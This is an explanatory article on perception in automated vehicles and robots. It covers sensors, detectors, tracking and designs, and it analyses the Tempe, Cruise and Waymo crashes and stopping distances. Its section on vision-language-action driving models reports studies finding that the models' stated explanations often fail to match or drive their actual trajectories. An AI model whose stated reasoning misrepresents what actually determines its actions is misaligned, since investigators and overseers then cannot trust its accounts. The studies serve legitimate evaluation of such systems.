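# Machine Perception in Autonomous Vehicles and Robots: Reliability, Failure and Safety

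## How machines turn sensor signals into a picture of their surroundings

Machine perception is how a robot or an automated vehicle turns raw sensor signals into information about its surroundings, such as where the road runs, which shapes are people, and how fast a cyclist is approaching. The perception system consists of the sensors and the software that detect, classify, locate and track these things. Other software uses this information to plan a path and to steer or brake. Driverless taxis and warehouse robots both work this way, though their sensors, speeds and surroundings differ greatly.

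The technology is already in public use. Waymo (2026), a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported in February that its vehicles had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human at the wheel. Anyone who investigates a collision between such a vehicle and a pedestrian has to determine whether the perception system failed to report the pedestrian, or reported her correctly and the planning software responded badly. The two failures look the same to a bystander, but only the first calls for better sensors or a better detector.

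### From a pedestrian to a brake command

Five kinds of sensor could detect a woman who steps off the kerb in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. A camera records the brightness and colour of the light she reflects. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to many points on her body. Radar sends out radio waves, and their echoes show how far away she is and how fast she is approaching or moving away. An ultrasonic sensor times echoes of sound too high for people to hear, and works over a few metres. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation her warm body gives off.

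Few machines carry all five. Waymo's current cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. They use short-range lidar to add centimetre-scale distances to the camera images, which matters when somebody walks close by or opens a car door.

A camera produces a grid of numbers and lidar produces a cloud of points, with no objects identified in either. A program called a detector searches this data for patterns. When it detects a pedestrian, it outputs a label ("pedestrian"), a box around the person and a confidence score. To place the box in space, the system also needs the distance to the pedestrian, which it takes from lidar or radar or estimates from the image. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the pedestrian's position.

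A single detection describes one moment, so a tracker links detections over time into one object with a position, a speed and a history. It needs rules for when to confirm an object and when to drop it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that acts only after a minimum number of images contain the object. This confirmation threshold filters out one-off errors but adds some delay. Trackers also retain an object through short gaps in detection. In the worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

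Misses in consecutive images are rarely independent. A detector that misses a car because of its odd shape or the low sun behind it will probably miss it in the next image too, since almost nothing has changed. This makes nine misses in a row more likely than one in a billion, which would be the probability if each image carried an independent one-in-ten chance of a miss.

Once the woman has a track, the software estimates whether she may keep crossing, return to the kerb or stand still. Waymo says its software predicts many possible paths for each road user before choosing the car's trajectory and speed. The planner then compares the woman's likely paths with the car's own and commands the car to brake.

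A car has to detect a pedestrian early enough to stop. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 22 metres. This includes 12 metres for braking on a slippery surface, 4 metres for the distance covered during 0.4 seconds of processing, and 6 metres for a safety margin and the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. At 22 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high in the image from the camera used in the study.

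### A detector's output is a scored guess

A neural network learns to detect pedestrians from labelled examples rather than written rules. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in thousands of images, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes come close to the human ones. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 such networks on CityPersons, a public collection of labelled street scenes. Each started from a network that others had trained on general photographs, then processed batches of eight street images for up to 50,000 rounds. For each place in an image, the network output a score for how strongly the image suggested a pedestrian centred there, an estimate of the pedestrian's height, and a small correction to the position. After each batch, training adjusted the network to reduce the gap between these outputs and the labels.

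The detector produces a long list of candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. The software removes boxes that largely overlap and discards those that score below a threshold. Suppose that at dusk a woman scores 0.35 and a life-size figure on a poster scores 0.40. Any threshold low enough to keep the woman also keeps the poster. Her score can be read as a 35% chance that she is real only if somebody has checked the detector's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

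To count errors, testers compare the surviving boxes with the human labels. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

A value of 0.5 commonly counts as a match for pedestrians. The miss rate is the share of labelled people without a match. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and partial concealment affect pedestrian detection, measures the miss rate at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because a detector's miss rate depends on the threshold.

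Feifel and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest clearly visible people within braking distance. Their test images contained 348 such people. Even at a threshold of 0.01, which accepts almost any detection, 7 of the 44 detectors still missed one person each, a miss rate of 0.29%. Keeping misses this low produced many "ghosts", or boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. The lowest rate was 0.48 per image, about one ghost for every two images. The best threshold also varied widely between training runs of the same design, so developers have to set it separately for each trained network.

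These detectors date from 2022 and processed single images, without a tracker to fill in missed detections or remove false ones. Newer detectors should make fewer errors of both kinds, but the trade-off between them remains, and a threshold chosen in good conditions may not suit bad ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that set their thresholds once, on familiar data, and then tested on changed data. It points out that neither method guarantees any particular miss rate in fog.

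### Types of perception error

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection (false negative) | The system does not report a real object | A woman in a dark coat crosses at dusk and no box appears |
| False detection (false positive) | The system reports an object although nothing is there | A reflection in a shop window produces a "pedestrian" in the lane |
| Misclassification | The system detects an object but gives it the wrong label | A woman pushing a bicycle gets the label "vehicle" |
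| Position error | The system puts a real object in the wrong place | The box stands on the pavement while the woman stands in the lane |
| Lost track | The tracker stops linking detections to the same object | She passes behind a van and reappears as a new object without a history |

The boundaries between these errors are less clear than the table implies. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a large position error can count as two errors, a miss where the woman is and a ghost where she is not. It also treats wrong speed as a separate error, since an error of about 3 metres per second is roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds misread traffic lights and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position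 on the map. One error can also cause another. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software lost the pedestrian's motion history when it changed the label it had given her.

An error's effect on the car's behavior often matters more for safety than the type of error. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with speed and distance errors that make a dangerous scene look safe, because both can keep the car from braking when it should. Ghost objects belong with errors that make a safe scene look dangerous, which can cause needless braking. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, describes how failing to detect the same vehicle may be hazardous when it is close to the car but harmless when it is far away.

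### Separate modules or one trained network

The steps described so far match a modular design, in which detection, tracking, prediction and planning are separate programs with defined outputs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most deployed vehicles still use modular designs, largely because questions remain about how to verify the alternatives. After a crash, an investigator with the logs can check whether the lidar data contained returns from the woman, whether the detector output a box for her, whether the tracker kept it, and whether she was in the planner's list when it did not command braking. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to locate the faulty module as the main advantage of modular design.

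The interfaces between modules are also a weakness. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how an early perception error grows as later modules build on it. If the detector passes on only its highest-scoring label, the planner can't take into account that the second label scored nearly as high.

An end-to-end network replaces the chain with one system trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands. It learns by imitating recorded human driving, or by trial and error with rewards. The investigator then has the input and the output but little readable information in between. Replaying the scene with the woman erased from the images would show whether her presence changed the car's path. If it did not, the replay alone cannot show whether the network failed to detect her or detected her but did not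 respond. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes how some designs therefore add readable side outputs, such as detected objects or a forecast of which space will be occupied. These help, but the trajectory may not depend on them.

Vision-language-action models, prominent in research in 2025 and 2026, add written language. A large model trained on images and text interprets the scene, and an attached component produces the trajectory. In another variant, which Hu and colleagues call dual-system, a slow language model guides a faster planner that can enforce physical limits. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents a model that uses images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. Within 99 milliseconds, the model writes a short explanation linking the scene to a driving decision and outputs a path for about the next six seconds. Its planning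 accuracy on difficult cases was up to 12% higher than that of a version that output only the path.

An investigator can treat a logged sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crossing" as evidence of why a vehicle took its path only if the path depended on that sentence. In Alpamayo, it need not. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that draws the path has access to the model's whole internal state, including the images, so the pixels showing the pedestrian can affect the path without passing through the words.

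In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the explanations of four such models affect their planned paths. They changed a model's explanation, kept the images the same and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the shift caused by rewording the explanation without changing its meaning. They compared the result with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, a successor of the first model, changing the stated decision moved the path at most about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

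They also checked whether the models' paths matched the directions stated in their text. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction, left or right, in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measure may account for part of the mismatch, since it uses the side on which the path ends, and a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Still, the result fits poorly with NVIDIA's report that further training had improved the consistency of reasoning and action by 37%. AutoVLA, another model in the test, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet rewriting its stated decision hardly changed its path, which suggests that its text describes the manoeuvre more than it causes it.

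More encouragingly, when the researchers erased an object that a model had named as its reason, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. This shows that the text responds to what is in the image, but it provides little evidence about whether models fail to mention pedestrians who are present.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. In 200 driving scenes, they found that extra training often improved the model's path while its explanation stayed the same or got worse. A model trained to explain itself may well drive better as a result, but its explanations can still be poor evidence after a crash.

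Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a middle course, a system trained end to end that still outputs objects, their attributes and road elements. A separate onboard layer checks each planned trajectory. This gives the investigator an object list again, plus a record of the trajectory check. The list may not fully explain the decision, because the components also pass learned internal signals to each other.

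### Broken parts, design limits and the human driver

If a woman in a dark coat never appears in the system's list of detected objects, something may have broken. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, gives the example of a radar fault that stops a system from reliably detecting objects in its path. But every part may also have worked as designed, and the design was inadequate for the situation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, calls this a functional insufficiency. Either the designers specified too little (for example, nobody required the system to detect people lying on the road), or a component performs too poorly at what they did specify.

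*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an object detector with too low a detection rate as an example of an insufficiency. This weakness leads to a dangerous output only under a triggering condition, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge. The seven detectors that missed a nearby pedestrian at a threshold of 0.01 were insufficient in this sense, but none was broken. A self-test for dead sensors would have found nothing, and a spare copy of the same detector would have missed the same person. The remedy is to improve the detector's design or restrict its use.

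How much a missed detection matters also depends on whether a human driver is watching the road. SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. Level 0 has no sustained automation. Level 1 systems steer or control speed, and Level 2 systems do both, while a human driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the machine performs the whole driving task and counts as an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system must bring itself to a safe state without help, and a Level 5 system has no limits on where it can drive. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only briefly.

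Millions of cars have Level 2 driver assistance, and the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that their drivers must remain fully engaged at all times. If such a system misses the woman, an attentive driver can still brake, but a car with a driverless ADS has no driver to step in. A miss rate that is tolerable in a Level 2 car can therefore be unacceptable in a driverless one.

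Level 3 and 4 systems work only on the roads and at the speeds, and in the weather and light, that their designers built them for. The standards call these conditions the operational design domain. One example from SAE International is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Narrowing the domain is a legitimate way to deal with a functional insufficiency, since a detector that fails at dusk can still serve a daytime shuttle. This works only if the vehicle can detect when it is leaving the domain, and light and weather can change during a trip. Another SAE example is a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines are worn for a short stretch, it relies on its map and the car in front, and when they disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

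## Tracing an accident to the perception error behind it

When an automated vehicle hits somebody, an investigator can follow the information about that person through the system, from the sensors to the brakes, asking a different question at each step to find where the information was missing or wrong.

| Question | Where to look | Typical remedy if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the person within sensor view? | Raw camera images, lidar points, radar echoes | Add or move sensors, or drive more slowly where people may step out |
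| Did the system detect her? | The detector's boxes and scores | Retrain the detector or lower its threshold |
| Did it label her correctly? | The label at each moment | Retrain the classifier, or brake for unidentified objects too |
| Did it keep track of her? | The start, end and history of her track | Change the rules for keeping and dropping tracks |
| Did it predict her movement correctly? | The predicted paths | Add the missing kinds of movement to the prediction software |
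| Did the car act on the prediction? | The planned path and the brake commands | Change the planner, the braking rules or the human's role |

The first "no" shows where the failure began, but the best place to fix it may be a later stage. For example, a planner that brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's lane can still brake for one that has been mislabelled. It is therefore worth answering all six questions, even after finding an error at the second.

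The answer to the first question can change from moment to moment. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (about 7.6 metres per second) and braked before it hit her. If the stopped vehicles hid her until the last half-second, a better detector would have helped very little, and the remedy would be to pass such queues more slowly. If a sensor had her in view earlier, the detector may have been at fault.

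Errors at the last two steps can occur even when detection works. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions a Waymo recall over software that could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for school buses with flashing lights and then drove on too early.

### Tempe, 2018: labels that kept changing

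On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from recorded data that Uber gave the investigators.

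| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
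| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman by radar and lidar well before she appeared in the forward camera's recording, which shows her only in the last two seconds. She was about 107 metres ahead 5.6 seconds before impact, with nothing between her and the car, which left ample room to stop.

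The failure began with how the software labelled her. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. The software used the label to assign the object a likely goal. It normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

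The software could have used the woman's earlier positions to correct a wrong guess about her goal, since a few seconds of observations would have shown her moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane. The system tracked her until the impact, as NTSB notes, and the tracker still had those positions. But whenever her label changed, the prediction software stopped using them and treated her as a new object, and a single position gives no speed or direction. For almost four seconds it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane like a vehicle, neither of which would have put her in the car's path.

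At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the way, and avoiding her would have required exceeding Uber's braking limits, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and restricted how abruptly braking could build up. The software classed this as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause to let the system check the hazard and look for another path, or to let the operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. The company was worried that false detections would make the car brake violently for no reason.

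After the pause, the system was designed to brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

In the last 1.2 seconds, the system therefore failed to act on what it had detected. It had wrongly labelled the object a bicycle, but it had correctly placed the object in the car's lane and predicted a collision, which was all the information it needed to brake. Uber later changed the prediction software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and made the car brake hard even when that could only soften the impact.

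According to the detailed description in NTSB's report, the software could label someone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It gave such pedestrians no explicit goal, but if it kept labelling somebody a pedestrian, it could still predict from their speed that they would cross. Press accounts have often blamed the crash on software that could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. One sentence of the report supports them, attributing the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalkers, but nothing in the detailed description ties the label to a crosswalk. The difference matters for the repair, because adding "crossing the road" to the list of pedestrian goals, as Uber later did, would not by itself have helped a woman whom the software classified in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

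The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and not a software error. Her account was streaming a television show at the time. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including from about six seconds to one second before impact.

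The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona didn't oversee testing sufficiently.

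The ADS recorded no sensor or system fault during the trip. The weakness was what ISO calls a functional insufficiency. It was foreseeable, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian under the car

Five years later, a robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian it had correctly labelled. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

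Two reports cover the crash. In one, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. In the other, the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024) merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and disputed parts of their account.

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi easily passed the first four questions. It had started tracking her 38 seconds before it hit her itself. It correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, and accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing. Koopman points out that under California's road rules, drivers should slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

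At 4.8 seconds, the paths that the robotaxi's software had predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her about two seconds later. Within another second the robotaxi stopped tracking her, and after that it labelled and tracked her only intermittently.

The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead of the car. The car sent steering and braking commands roughly half a second later. It sent them because it had detected something in the space ahead, not because it was tracking a pedestrian. The system was designed to presume that such an object might be a vulnerable person. The car was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

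Cruise wrote in the blog post releasing the findings that the car "unavoidably struck her". But Koopman cites Exponent's own calculation that braking the moment she entered the lane would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Few human drivers react in under 0.8 seconds, so "unavoidably" may be fair by a human standard, but it is harder to defend for a machine whose makers advertise its fast reactions. Exponent also accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

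The six questions apply again after the impact, because the car then had to decide whether to stay put or move. A camera on its left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar. The system briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. The collision software had also misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped.

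Cruise named a map error as a contributing factor, since the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication, reported that Exponent had identified three errors behind the decision to drive on, about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car was. The car stopped dragging her because its software detected a spinning wheel, though it never identified a trapped person. If it hadn't detected the wheel, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

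Pulling over is a common minimal-risk manoeuvre, an automatic move to a safer state when a vehicle cannot carry on normally. In the Cruise accident, it caused a large part of the harm. Better detection of people under the car would address this, but so would a simpler rule. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, and concludes that this could have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then.

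### Waymo's utility pole and hidden police officer

A detected object can also have the right position and still count for too little. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

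- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided anyway.

The filing does not define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which would let a car drive over a plastic bag without an emergency stop. If so, the error is closest to a wrong label, because the system detected the pole but misjudged how much harm hitting it would do. Waymo corrected both the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles. The map correction gives some protection even if the score is wrong again, because a hard road edge in the map keeps the car away from the pole.

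Waymo's hand-signal recall, number 26E087, concerns a robotaxi that obeyed a police officer's signal to stop and then disregarded it. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, officers were directing traffic at an intersection on 8 May 2026 when crossing traffic briefly hid the one who had stopped the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

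The car detected the officer and responded correctly to the signal, but it failed to treat the order to stop as still in force once the officer was out of sight. An ordinary tracker would not solve this, because it estimates where a hidden person is but does not retain that person's instructions. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the perception software deleted the order or the planner ignored it. The other vehicle needs a separate analysis. It was apparently out of sensor view when the robotaxi moved, which is why the officer's signal mattered.

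The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, notes that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

In the Tempe, San Francisco and hand-signal crashes, the system had useful information and stopped using it a few seconds later. That information was a walking woman's earlier positions in Tempe, the presence of a pedestrian whom a car had just hit in San Francisco, and an order to stop in the hand-signal crash. Testing a detector on single images can't reveal this kind of error, because its answer for each image may be reasonable. Finding the error requires recorded or staged sequences in which labels change and people disappear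 behind other things.

### What the logs can and cannot establish

Logs are good evidence of the order of events. In Tempe, they showed that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that the sensors had missed her in the dark. The NTSB also found that the speeds and movements in Uber's data matched those recorded by Volvo's modules. It could not check the labels and predicted paths in the same way, because only Uber's system had recorded them.

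Even good logs leave gaps of a few tenths of a second, which can matter. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the Uber vehicle's gradual slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel. In the Cruise data, Koopman found that figures in the same report differed by 0.6 seconds on when the Nissan stopped.

Logs record that a label changed, but not why. Investigators have to find the reason by experiment, such as by running the same scene again without the bicycle. Video is also an unreliable guide to what a person could have seen. In the dashcam video from Tempe, the woman emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. When police returned at the same hour, an officer driving the car slowly could see a similarly dressed colleague from 194 metres away. That officer knew where to look, but NTSB investigators also found that visibility was considerably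 better than the video suggested.

Estimating what would have happened under another design requires simulation, usually by a company with an interest in the result. In Uber's simulation, its newer software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time. That is plausible, but Uber ran the test after it had changed the software with this crash in mind.

Outsiders often see much less than the investigators did. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its investigation did not cover the safety of the cars. A 2024 commentary from Stanford CIS, the law school's Center for Internet and Society, describes Exponent's analysis as heavily redacted and Exponent as known for working with defendants. The redactions cover even the direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her, which makes it much harder for outsiders to judge whether the robotaxi should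 have foreseen her path.

Recall filings tend to be vaguer still. In the utility-pole filing, Waymo entered "not reported" for the cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes drives into freeway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, which leaves open whether perception failed. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA about a May 2026 collision in Austin, Texas, which appears to be the hand-signal crash, also leaves out important details. The copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026) describes the car stopping where police are directing traffic, then moving into the intersection "after cross traffic cleared". It does not mention an officer's signal to the robotaxi or the loss of view. Someone who read only this account would probably attribute the crash to a misjudged gap in traffic.

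### Why one crash usually has several causes

Vehicles have several layers of protection, so a serious crash usually requires more than one of them to fail. In Tempe, any of at least three changes might have saved the woman's life. For example, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or soften the impact. Uber's later software would also have braked early, if the company's simulation is right.

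The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have been enough. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with this braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real results would probably have been somewhat worse.

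When changing any one of several factors would have prevented a crash, calling one of them "the cause" is partly a choice. The NTSB put the operator first, but its own rules keep it from assigning blame, and most of its recommendations concern how companies and governments manage testing. Quinn Emanuel observed that the San Francisco crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true, but adds that a robotaxi must respond reasonably to the vast majority of dangerous events that others cause. The robotaxi also would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed where it stopped.

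An assessor can list every layer that could have prevented the harm and check what the developer has done about each. Uber's response to Tempe does fairly well by this measure. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed how its software predicted movement, ended the one-second pause in braking, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and put a second person back in the car. It also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gave all of these layers more time to work.

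## Working out how far and how reliably a vehicle must see

When Uber cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph, it also cut the distance at which its cars had to detect somebody by more than 60%. A car has to detect a pedestrian while it still has room to stop, and the room it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay between the person coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration. An assessor adds a few metres to allow for position errors and to leave a gap between the stopped car and the person.

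The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. It does not include the margin.

| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m | 15 m | 21 m |
| 45 mph | 10 m | 39 m | 61 m |
| 70 mph | 16 m | 86 m | 138 m |

Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a car at 70 mph needs almost six times as much room to stop as one at 25 mph. The wet figures are less certain than the dry ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt but 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. A deceleration of 4 m/s² corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.4. At 0.1, a car travelling at 45 mph would need more than 200 metres to stop.

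The delay includes the time the software takes to confirm a detection. If a tracker waits for three more images at ten images a second, a car going 45 mph travels another 6 metres.

### The last chance to brake in Tempe

In Tempe, Uber's system detected the woman about 107 metres away, roughly twice the distance it needed, but it did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 22 metres from her, going by the speeds in the NTSB's report.

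Whether the car could still have stopped depends on how quickly its braking could build up. Uber limited this rate to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². The table compares this limit with three alternatives.

| Braking | Latest start that would have stopped the car in time | Impact speed if braking had begun at 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits in 2018) | 2.2 s before impact | About 35 mph |
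| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 1.7 s | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 1.5 s | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (all the grip the road offered) | 1.1 s | Stops just short of her |

The car actually hit her at 39 mph. Removing the one-second pause in braking while keeping the other limits would therefore have taken only about 4 mph off the impact speed. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have taken off about 21 mph. According to Waymo (2023), every additional 7 mph doubles a pedestrian's odds of serious injury or death. By that rule of thumb, the first change would have cut the odds by about a third, and the second by about seven-eighths.

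These figures assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the car's speed changed evenly between the recorded moments. An error of a metre or two in the distance would change the impact speeds by a few mph. The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn. If the braking had added to that slowing, the 35 mph in the first row would be about 31 mph.

The table also counts only a full stop as success. In most runs of Volvo's simulation, emergency braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact prevented the collision by slowing the car enough for the woman to walk out of its way.

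NTSB estimated, more cautiously, that an attentive driver using full braking would have had to start about 2 seconds before impact, rather than 1.1. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time remaining, although a car braking to a standstill covers only half the distance it would at constant speed in the same time.

By 2.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's limits, and the software still predicted that the woman would stay in the next lane. Better emergency braking could have made the crash much less severe, but to stop within those limits the car needed a correct prediction about a second earlier than it got one.

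### From metres to pixels and laser points

A distant person also has to be large enough in the sensor data for the software to recognise. In the pedestrian study by Feifel and colleagues, an adult 22 metres away was about 190 pixels tall, and doubling the distance would halve that height. The next table shows how many pixels tall a 1.7-metre adult and a 1.1-metre child would be in images from the same camera. It also estimates how many points would land on each in one sweep of a lidar whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions. The lidar estimates are based on widths of 0.5 metres for the adult and 0.3 metres for the child.

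| Stopping distance | Adult, pixels tall | Child, pixels tall | Adult, lidar points | Child, lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 m (45 mph, dry) | 107 | 69 | 46 | 18 |
| 61 m (45 mph, wet) | 69 | 44 | 19 | 7 |
| 86 m (70 mph, dry) | 49 | 31 | 9 | 4 |
| 138 m (70 mph, wet) | 30 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of them. One point on a child may show that something is there, but not what it is. A longer lens or a denser lidar would put more pixels or lidar points on an object, but would usually narrow the view or produce more data to process.

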